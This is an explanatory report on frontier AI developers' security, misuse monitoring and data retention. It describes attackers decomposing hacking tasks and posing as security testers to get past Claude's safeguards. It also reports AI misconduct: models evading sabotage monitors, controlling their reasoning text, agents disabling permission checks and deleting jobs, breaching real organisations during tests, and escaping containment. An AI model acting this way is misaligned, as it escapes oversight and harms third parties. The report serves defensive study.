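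AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies, so developers monitor them too. OpenAI monitors complete records of what Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attempt sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors, but as with sandbagging, that doesn't show it would do so unprompted.

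Anthropic's monitoring was uneven in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one monitor covered every answer with extended reasoning from the company's common agent tools, but another covered only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. About 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of the report.

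In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although monitoring still didn't cover all staff and all use of sensitive clusters.

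Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These records would help investigators, but they would also be a valuable target because an intruder could learn from them how the company builds its models.

### Which attackers developers say they can stop

A security commitment is much easier to judge when it names an attacker. The main developers differ widely on this.

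| Developer | Attackers it says it can withstand, or the standard it sets | Position on states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that handle weights, untargeted state campaigns | Says it can't reliably stop a sophisticated state attack |
| OpenAI | Names none in its action plan or Astra safety overview | Makes no claim in either document |
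| Google DeepMind | Recommends security slightly above SL2 at its cyber threshold | Sets no goal there of stopping a leading state |
| Meta | Names none; protects its most dangerous models as far as "commercially practicable" | Makes no claim in that commitment |
| xAI | A motivated attacker without state backing, in its August 2025 framework | Leaves states out of its claim |

Anthropic gives the most detail. It first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included more than 100 new security controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles. The standard does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with similar resources.

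The ASL-3 standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic added this exclusion in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 protections. Before that, its policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would stop them.

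By August 2026, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-day exploits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* credits the company with stating this openly. The same document listed ten controls on weights, such as hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, but redacted caveats on six without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell which of the ten work as described.

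Anthropic's current policy recommends stronger security for the whole industry than the company commits to on its own. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the policy recommends SL4 for all developers, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The commentary objects that Anthropic should be trying very hard to meet at least the standard it thinks everyone should be required to meet. Anthropic would probably reply that acting alone would set it back against competitors and leave equally capable models elsewhere just as easy to steal. That is a reason not to guarantee SL4, but a company could still publish a plan with dates for reaching it.

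OpenAI's measures for Astra may be as strong as Anthropic's or stronger, but OpenAI doesn't name an attacker they should stop, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a failure. Google's recommendation is easier to interpret, but RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and it is unclear whether a standard "slightly above" it does. A recommended minimum is also weak evidence of a company's actual defences, and Google has defended large networks against state hackers for many years.

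*Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall, a level designed to stop criminals and disgruntled staff. If that is right, the industry's protection for models that can break into hardened systems is not designed to stop states, which have the most to gain from stealing them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Controls on weights don't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's answers. The rival needs computing power and a reasonably good model to start with, and its copy gains only some of the original's abilities, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets all of them at once. But distillation looks like ordinary paid use, and limits on outbound data don't stop it because the developer means to send answers to customers.

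In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with all three companies. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved.

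The practice is hard to stop, probably because each account's use can look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how many requests one set of credentials can make. A copier can evade it by opening more accounts, so the developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together.

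Anthropic also makes the answers less useful for training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as one that involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities such as coding, hacking and biology. If each exchange counts as a transcript, the smallest of the three alleged campaigns involved about 15 times that many transcripts.

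Anthropic's first defence against copying, in use since Claude Opus 4, shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A newer one covers the remarks an agent makes between actions, which can also reveal how it is solving a problem. When a remark is 50 to 500 tokens long, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces it with a shorter paraphrase. This leaves rivals with less reasoning to train their own models on, while customers still get the result.

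Anthropic tested the defences by training other models on real transcripts. The benefit to the copier clearly fell in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. This is good evidence because, unlike a count of banned accounts, it measures what a rival would gain. As of the report, however, the newer defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A bug had also weakened the paraphrasing on one product for a few days after launch. The defences also let honest customers see less of how an agent reached its answer, which may make its mistakes harder to catch.

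Anthropic expects that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation will make stealing a model's weights comparatively more attractive. A developer that strengthens these measures should therefore also review how well its weights are protected.

### Failures at developers and suppliers

The known failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved ordinary mistakes and breaches at suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at its analytics supplier Mixpanel had taken data about API customers, including names, email addresses and approximate locations. The data would help a criminal write convincing fake messages to people who hold API keys.

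A few months later, outsiders found a draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and internal test results. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic's website system made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting. Anthropic had to confirm the model's existence earlier than planned. The leak didn't let anyone use the model, but it revealed to potential attackers that a valuable target existed.

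In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they could access several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the breach and found that no one had reached model weights or customer data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, apparently describing the same breach, says that unauthorised users reached Mythos on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but the two weeks of access show that it wasn't monitoring that route closely enough.

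A longer failure affected the outside workers who rate Claude's answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, their traffic ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the suppliers, took part in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also stopped recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no warning. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A simple precaution would have been to log the classifiers' verdicts even when blocking was off.

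The developers did not report stolen weights in any of these cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but RAND warns that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks. A developer with weak monitoring may report no theft because it failed to notice one. The incidents are better evidence about which defences to prioritise. SL1 to SL3 measures address problems such as a public-by-default website and a supplier's leaky platform, which an air-gapped data centre would not have prevented.

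### Whether strong security is worth the delay

Strong security slows research because staff wait for approvals, can't use convenient outside software and find it harder to move data between experiments. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the levels below it, though its experts disagreed widely about by how much. When OpenAI tightened its internal security in August 2026, a significant amount of work on Astra had to wait for safer systems.

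Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a project to build small versions of the company's main workflows under extreme security and measure the lost productivity. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to concentrate on ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built the prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future, though it had put little work into the matching physical security. It published no figure for the lost productivity, so outsiders still can't check how much the strictest measures would slow its work.

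The argument for accepting the delay is that a theft can't be undone, whereas a company can recover from a slow quarter. A state that stole the weights in December would still have them after the developer finished its secure data centre in June. Secure facilities also take a long time to build, which makes it riskier to put off the work. A developer can't add shielded buildings or specialised chips in the week it discovers that its model is dangerous.

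How much model theft matters depends on how long the stolen model stays valuable. If Anthropic was right in June that many other developers would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, a state that stole it would gain a lead of months, and it would make little sense to spend heavily on protecting that one model for years. The lead would still matter because defenders are trying to repair their software during those months. An intruder who remains in the network could also steal each new model as it appears.

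The productivity objection is strongest against restrictions that burden researchers every day, such as full isolation. It is much weaker against closing public folders, checking suppliers' platforms and logging all use of sensitive clusters, which take little effort and would have prevented or exposed several of the known failures. It is also weak against planning buildings and hardware early, which costs money but doesn't slow today's experiments. A drafter can therefore require the basic controls and long-term preparation immediately, and apply the most disruptive restrictions only when a model reaches a capability threshold.

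That threshold would have to come early. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but none can yet. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Even a fully prepared developer would have to start switching to SL5 months before its tests showed that a model needed it.

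## Monitoring deployed models for misuse

Some attackers get past the real-time filters. Developers rely on monitoring to find them, usually by looking at what an account has done over hours, days or weeks.

### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts with automated flags. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that each check for one kind of harm during a conversation. Anthropic can respond to a flag without blocking anything, by adding instructions that steer the model's answer or by investigating a pattern of violations on the account. At OpenAI, an account that reaches a set risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one.

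Developers can follow real-time checks with slower analysis of past traffic. To look for possible hacking, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation. This can expose an account whose requests look harmless one by one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends keeping logs as a cost-effective way to find patterns that real-time checks miss, though a developer's retention rules limit how far back it can look.

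The developer then compares suspicious accounts with threat intelligence, which is information about known attackers, such as the internet addresses and tools they use. A match can mean that a criminal opened the account or took it over from an honest customer. Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and monitors hacker forums, messaging platforms and social media.

Human investigators handle the cases that remain unclear. The Forum considers human review better than automated review for these cases, but slow, hard to scale and a privacy concern in itself.

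| Response | Effect on an attacker | Cost if the user is honest |
|---|---|---|
| New login or extra identity check | Stops someone who has only a stolen password | A short interruption |
| Lower quota | Slows an automated attack | Large jobs take longer |
| Stricter blocking or a lower access tier | Removes much of the help with exploits | Legitimate security testing stops |
| Suspension or ban | Ends use of that account | The customer loses the service |
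| Notice to the victim | Helps the target find and remove an intruder | Staff time spent on a false alarm |

OpenAI may also invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which suits a penetration tester who has been using an ordinary account. It calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" because some of the flagged work is valuable defence. A ban does more harm when the account belongs to an API customer whose product has thousands of users, because all of them lose access. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic so that it can restrict one person without affecting the others.

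### Why one request tells so little

An attacker can split a harmful task into steps that each look routine, or spread the steps over several accounts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers built by prompting a language model are vulnerable to both tactics.

A developer can better judge whether a user is an attacker by looking at the user's related requests together than by looking at each one alone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.3 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each of 40 related requests. One request multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by only 1.3, but all 40 together multiply them by 1.3 to the power of 40, or about 36,000.

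| What the developer considers | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 100,000 |
| One request | 1 in 77,000 |
| Five requests, if the attacker spreads the 40 over eight accounts | 1 in 27,000 |
| All 40 requests | 27%, or roughly 1 in 4 |
| All 40, plus a match with threat intelligence that is 50 times likelier for an attacker | 95% |

The calculation assumes that a user's requests are independent once we know whether the user is an attacker. Real requests are not independent in this way. A hired tester who scans one server will probably scan 39 more, so the later requests add little evidence. If the 40 requests carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the chance would be about 1 in 7,300. Multiplying the scores of single requests would make honest professionals look far too suspicious, so developers need to test their monitoring on whole histories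 of real attackers and real testers.

Even so, monitoring many requests, sessions or accounts together (cross-session monitoring) has a large advantage. This advantage depends on recognising that several accounts belong to one attacker, for example because they share payment details or give the model nearly identical instructions.

Developers can also use these probabilities to choose a response. If a developer banned every account with a 27% chance of belonging to an attacker, it would ban nearly three ordinary users for each attacker. That level of suspicion justifies having a person investigate or asking the user to log in again. A ban makes more sense after further evidence, such as the threat-intelligence match in the last row.

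### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case of an attacker splitting up work in this way. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

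The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude without the wider context, so each task looked acceptable. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation or taking particular data. In Anthropic's example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

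Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because of the "sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

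Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell whether it took days or months to detect. Detection came too late to prevent the confirmed break-ins. The attackers' speed made them conspicuous, and a group that worked at the pace of a busy human security tester might have gone undetected for longer.

The published evidence has other gaps. Anthropic names no victims and doesn't explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. It also gives no indicators of compromise, such as addresses, domains and file signatures, that would let other defenders search their networks for the same intruder. The estimate of 80% to 90% is based on Anthropic's own analysis of request volumes and timing. A later Anthropic report drew a similar complaint from a user on X, quoted in The National (2026), who dismissed it as "stuff that cannot be verified".

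Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account, because its report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But the report also makes its product look worse by disclosing that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The broad account is credible, since a company gains little by inventing a successful attack that used its own model. The attribution and the exact degree of autonomy deserve more caution.

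### What the 2026 threat reports add

By 2026, attackers with fewer resources were using the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For several of the hacking cases, it includes indicators of compromise, which the 2025 account lacked.

| Attacker | Reported scale | What made monitoring harder |
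|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage actor | More than 20 organisations targeted | AI agents rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organisations targeted | Parallel projects, with targets and instructions saved between sessions |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | A month of work entirely on stolen API keys |
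| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Data from about 200 customers of one breached software supplier | About three weeks of attacks on one victim's API key |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days | An automatic switch to each victim's keys after a theft |

Stolen API keys are a serious problem for account-level monitoring. The attacker's requests are mixed with the ordinary work of a customer who may have passed every identity check, and the customer pays for them. Requiring a new login doesn't stop the attacker, because software can use an API key without anyone signing in. The developer has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, then tell the owner to replace the key rather than ban the account, since a ban would punish the first victim of the theft.

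The speed of detection also matters. Some of the ShinyHunters breaches took only two or three hours from first access to full control or bulk data theft, so a developer that analyses traffic overnight could identify the attacker too late to protect the target. It could still prevent the next attack, which is worthwhile because criminals may keep using the same key, as they did for three weeks in one case.

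None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The absence of such cases is mildly encouraging, but Fable was on sale for only part of the last three months of the period, and attackers may have used it without Anthropic noticing.

Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins at other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models and incident work by its security firm Mandiant. It describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it has for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned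 to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. Investigators who study victims' networks can find attacks that no AI company has flagged, so their cases are a useful check on a developer's monitoring.

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two groups of accounts, both probably from China, that wrote social media posts about data centres and tariffs. Few real people responded to the posts. The operators had used virtual private networks to get round OpenAI's block on users in China. Some also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, from which OpenAI learned how they planned to avoid detection on Facebook.

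None of these documents shows how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and OpenAI's figure of two networks a month could mean that attackers are rare or that OpenAI finds few of them. The reports are better evidence of how attackers behave, and a developer can use them to decide what its monitors should look for.

### Watching the model's own conduct

An AI agent can also do damage when its user means no harm, for example by deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. OpenAI therefore added a second kind of monitoring when it released Astra. An automated system reviews the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions. The system can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to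 let the agent continue. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

OpenAI says this monitoring covers all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, but the system card lists gaps. OpenAI doesn't apply it in the older Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through a newer interface contain nothing that links them to earlier ones. OpenAI still checks these requests, but it can't reassemble the whole task or pause it automatically. The system also runs alongside the agent without delaying its actions, so an agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes.

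Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is informative, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's. Astra tends to write less, and it often omits or understates the evidence a monitor needs. It also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%.

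Monitors with access to the agent's actions are harder to evade. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that covered both its reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's production system was less effective because Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority rating that alerts the security team at once. The sensitive monitor was built for the test with little concern for false alarms, but a system covering every customer has to take them into account. A drafter should therefore ask how often a developer's monitors raise an alert urgent enough for someone to act on it in time.

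#### Incidents that monitoring missed or companies kept quiet

The incidents of 2026 show what happens when models are not closely monitored. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs out of 141,006, with four of the six affecting the same organisation.

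The earliest incident happened in April, so it went unnoticed for at least three months. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem, since someone who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic could find the six runs because it had kept the transcripts and could search them all.

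A misconfigured test environment, run by another company, had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Both companies had removed protections to measure dangerous abilities and had not monitored the tests closely enough to compensate. A monitoring policy that covers only customers would not cover the tests in which these incidents happened.

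OpenAI's agents were also involved in other incidents. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, names the company Modal as a second victim besides Hugging Face. Earlier that year, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

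OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). If so, OpenAI failed to disclose the incident promptly, and better detection would not have informed the public sooner. OpenAI promised in September to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. Useful rules would set a deadline for telling the affected organisation and apply even when the damage seems small.

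### What monitoring cannot see

Open-weight models are the clearest gap in monitoring, since an attacker who downloads one and runs it privately sends no requests to any developer. OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy for covert online operations it described in February emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. Yet the operators in its June report used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI doesn't know why. Hosted models may have been better or more convenient for them. A ban hinders an attacker most when the hosted model is much stronger than anything available for download, so monitoring becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up.

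Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one. If the attacker in the calculation above sent ten of the 40 requests to each of four developers, each developer would put the risk at 1 in 7,300. None would have reason to investigate unless the companies shared what they saw.

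Monitors also miss misuse on a developer's own platform. Anthropic found one Russian influence operation, which used Claude to produce daily radio content in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Outsiders can't work out the miss rate from published incidents, because companies choose which ones to reveal. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may misbehave more often, but the company also publishes far more about them, so judging developers by such a count would favor those that disclose less.

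A developer could measure part of the miss rate by hiring outside testers to run simulated campaigns from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning its monitoring staff. It could publish the share of campaigns that staff caught, how long detection took and how many simulated targets the testers had reached by then. The results would apply only to attackers who behave like the testers, and a small exercise would leave the miss rate uncertain. If staff caught all of 20 campaigns, the upper limit on the true miss rate would still be 14% at 95% confidence. With all of 60 caught, the limit would be about 5%.

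## Monitoring business customers without keeping or reading their data

A developer can compare a customer's requests over days or weeks only if someone keeps a record of them, and many businesses don't want the developer to have that record. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering its strictest privacy terms on its strongest models because this monitoring requires a record. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced systems meant to keep the monitoring possible without giving their staff the data.

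### What providers keep by default

OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Under OpenAI's data terms as of late November 2026, these logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer agrees, but it can still store the data for monitoring.

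Customers who want OpenAI to keep less of their data must apply for approval. Once approved, they can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but lets product features store the data they need, or zero data retention (ZDR), which also turns off storage in OpenAI's two main interfaces for generating text. Either way, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States must also be approved for such controls.

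ZDR has gaps that a buyer could easily miss. File uploads, fine-tuning, batch jobs and OpenAI's hosted agents may store content even for a ZDR customer. To answer faster, OpenAI can hold an encrypted, partly processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model. Anthropic's ordinary ZDR agreement has similar limits. For example, it may not cover data that third-party websites process during a web search. ZDR limits only what both companies keep after they answer a prompt. Their computers still have to process each prompt to answer it, and classifiers can still check it.

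### Why banks, hospitals and law firms ask for ZDR

Banks hold information that could move share prices, law firms hold material protected by legal privilege, and rules often restrict who may see such records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, already trained and cleared for the work. They also found it burdensome to add another company that stores sensitive data, because they would have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and audit the new storage.

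Attackers can also steal a copy that the provider keeps. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test that used nearly 2 million bait prompts and found breaches at three AI providers. Someone tried stolen Amazon Web Services keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise rather than a control. McDaniel works at GitGuardian, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for protecting passwords and keys. But the warning is sound, since a contract can't stop an intruder from reading prompts while the provider is processing them.

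The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an outside company to store personal data under a contract, with limits on purpose and duration. OpenAI also lets customers with a US health-data agreement process patient information under some arrangements in which it retains content. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore goes too far in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. For many firms, the obstacle is probably a promise to clients or an internal rule, though even these may take longer to change than a developer takes to release its next model.

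### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for at least 30 days. It deletes them automatically afterwards, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule applied on every platform, so customers couldn't avoid it by using Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because it already retained data from consumer accounts.

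The existing terms still applied to older Claude models, but Anthropic made ZDR unavailable in any workspace where staff could use one of its Covered Models. A firm that wanted both Fable and ZDR for older models would have had to use the older models in a separate workspace.

Besides the need to look across many sessions and accounts, Anthropic cited stolen corporate credentials, which were involved in some of the misuse it had seen and are hard to detect without looking for abnormal behaviour. This weakens the usual case for exempting reputable firms from monitoring, since criminals can take over their accounts.

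According to Anthropic, enterprises generally understood the value of retention, but many found it difficult to use models under its 30-day retention rule, especially in regulated industries. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says PSP looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. Outsiders couldn't yet compare how well the two approaches worked, because OpenAI was still testing PSP with early customers and, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out, had not published the technical details.

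Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers and discussed it with every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. EFS was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

CX Today's headline is misleading in two ways. Anthropic's terms offer temporary ZDR on the Fable models but not on Mythos. EFS also doesn't end retention, because customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* explains.

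### Where the two companies stand now

OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to OpenAI's terms and technical documentation by the consultancy Convective. In late November, Anthropic still described EFS as being introduced in phases, and it had extended temporary ZDR to Fable 5.2. That exemption covers customers' internal business applications. Some products built on Claude may also offer it to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic.

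Anthropic is therefore providing its strongest generally available models to some customers without the records it considered necessary in June. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. But if a criminal steals a login from one of these customers, Anthropic could miss the attack in the way the June rule was meant to prevent. The only reason Anthropic gives for accepting this gap is a smooth transition to EFS.

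OpenAI's position is also less absolute than its August announcement suggests. Its terms now include six arrangements for business data.

| OpenAI arrangement | What remains after a request | Whether OpenAI's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs at OpenAI for up to 30 days | In some cases |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Whatever product features store, but no text in abuse logs | Not through the abuse logs |
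| ZDR | No content, if the customer uses only eligible features | No |
| ZDR with PSP | Selected exchanges in the customer's own storage | Only if the customer shares them |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on systems OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Exchanges that classifiers flag as possible violations | Yes |

Suspected child abuse images are an exception to the privacy terms, because OpenAI keeps them for manual review even under ZDR.

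The terms let OpenAI impose Safety Retention or Private Retention on particular customers by making a model ineligible for ZDR, after notifying them in writing. Safety Retention must be reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but the terms set no such condition for Private Retention. A bank that chooses OpenAI because of ZDR could therefore have its content retained later, though under Private Retention OpenAI's staff would not normally read it. A buyer who depends on ZDR should negotiate a minimum notice period and the right to keep using an older model under the old terms.

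### How the two systems differ

| | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Customer's Amazon or Azure storage | Customer's Amazon, Azure or Google storage, if it opts in |
| Who holds the keys | OpenAI, and also the customer if it turns on customer-managed keys | Customer, if it opts in |
| What the provider's software reads | Live requests, then exchanges selected by a classifier or a sampling rule | Live requests, then a rolling window of traffic |
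| What signal the provider's staff get | Alert category and severity | None described in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer examines the content; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |
| Who pays | Customer provides the storage | Customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer; Anthropic charges nothing |
| Remaining exceptions | Suspected child abuse images, Safety Retention, legal duties | None listed in the announcement |

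EFS may have exceptions even though none are listed. OpenAI notes that US law requires frontier model providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic can't waive that duty in a contract. Anthropic's standard 30-day rule also has exceptions for safety investigations and legal requirements. Its EFS terms should state whether a safety investigation or legal requirement could let its staff see data in a customer's storage.

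Some of the protection depends on which settings the customer chooses. EFS offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a firm that turns on only customer-owned storage may not get the privacy it expects. For PSP, Convective explains that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record if the customer has turned on customer-managed keys. This implies that without them, OpenAI could decrypt a record with its own key if it could also reach the storage. A customer with strict confidentiality duties therefore has good reason to turn them on.

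The two systems also store different amounts. PSP encrypts an exchange and writes it to the customer's storage if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of the record. Storing only some exchanges limits how much sensitive text accumulates, but could weaken detection.

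The earlier example of an attacker who sends 40 routine-looking requests shows by how much. If the classifier refers none of them, the software can analyze only the sampled requests. The table uses that example's odds, but its sampling rates are invented.

| Share of requests sampled | Requests stored on average | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 25% | 10 | 1 in 7,300 |
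| 50% | 20 | 1 in 530 |
| 100% | 40 | about 1 in 4 |

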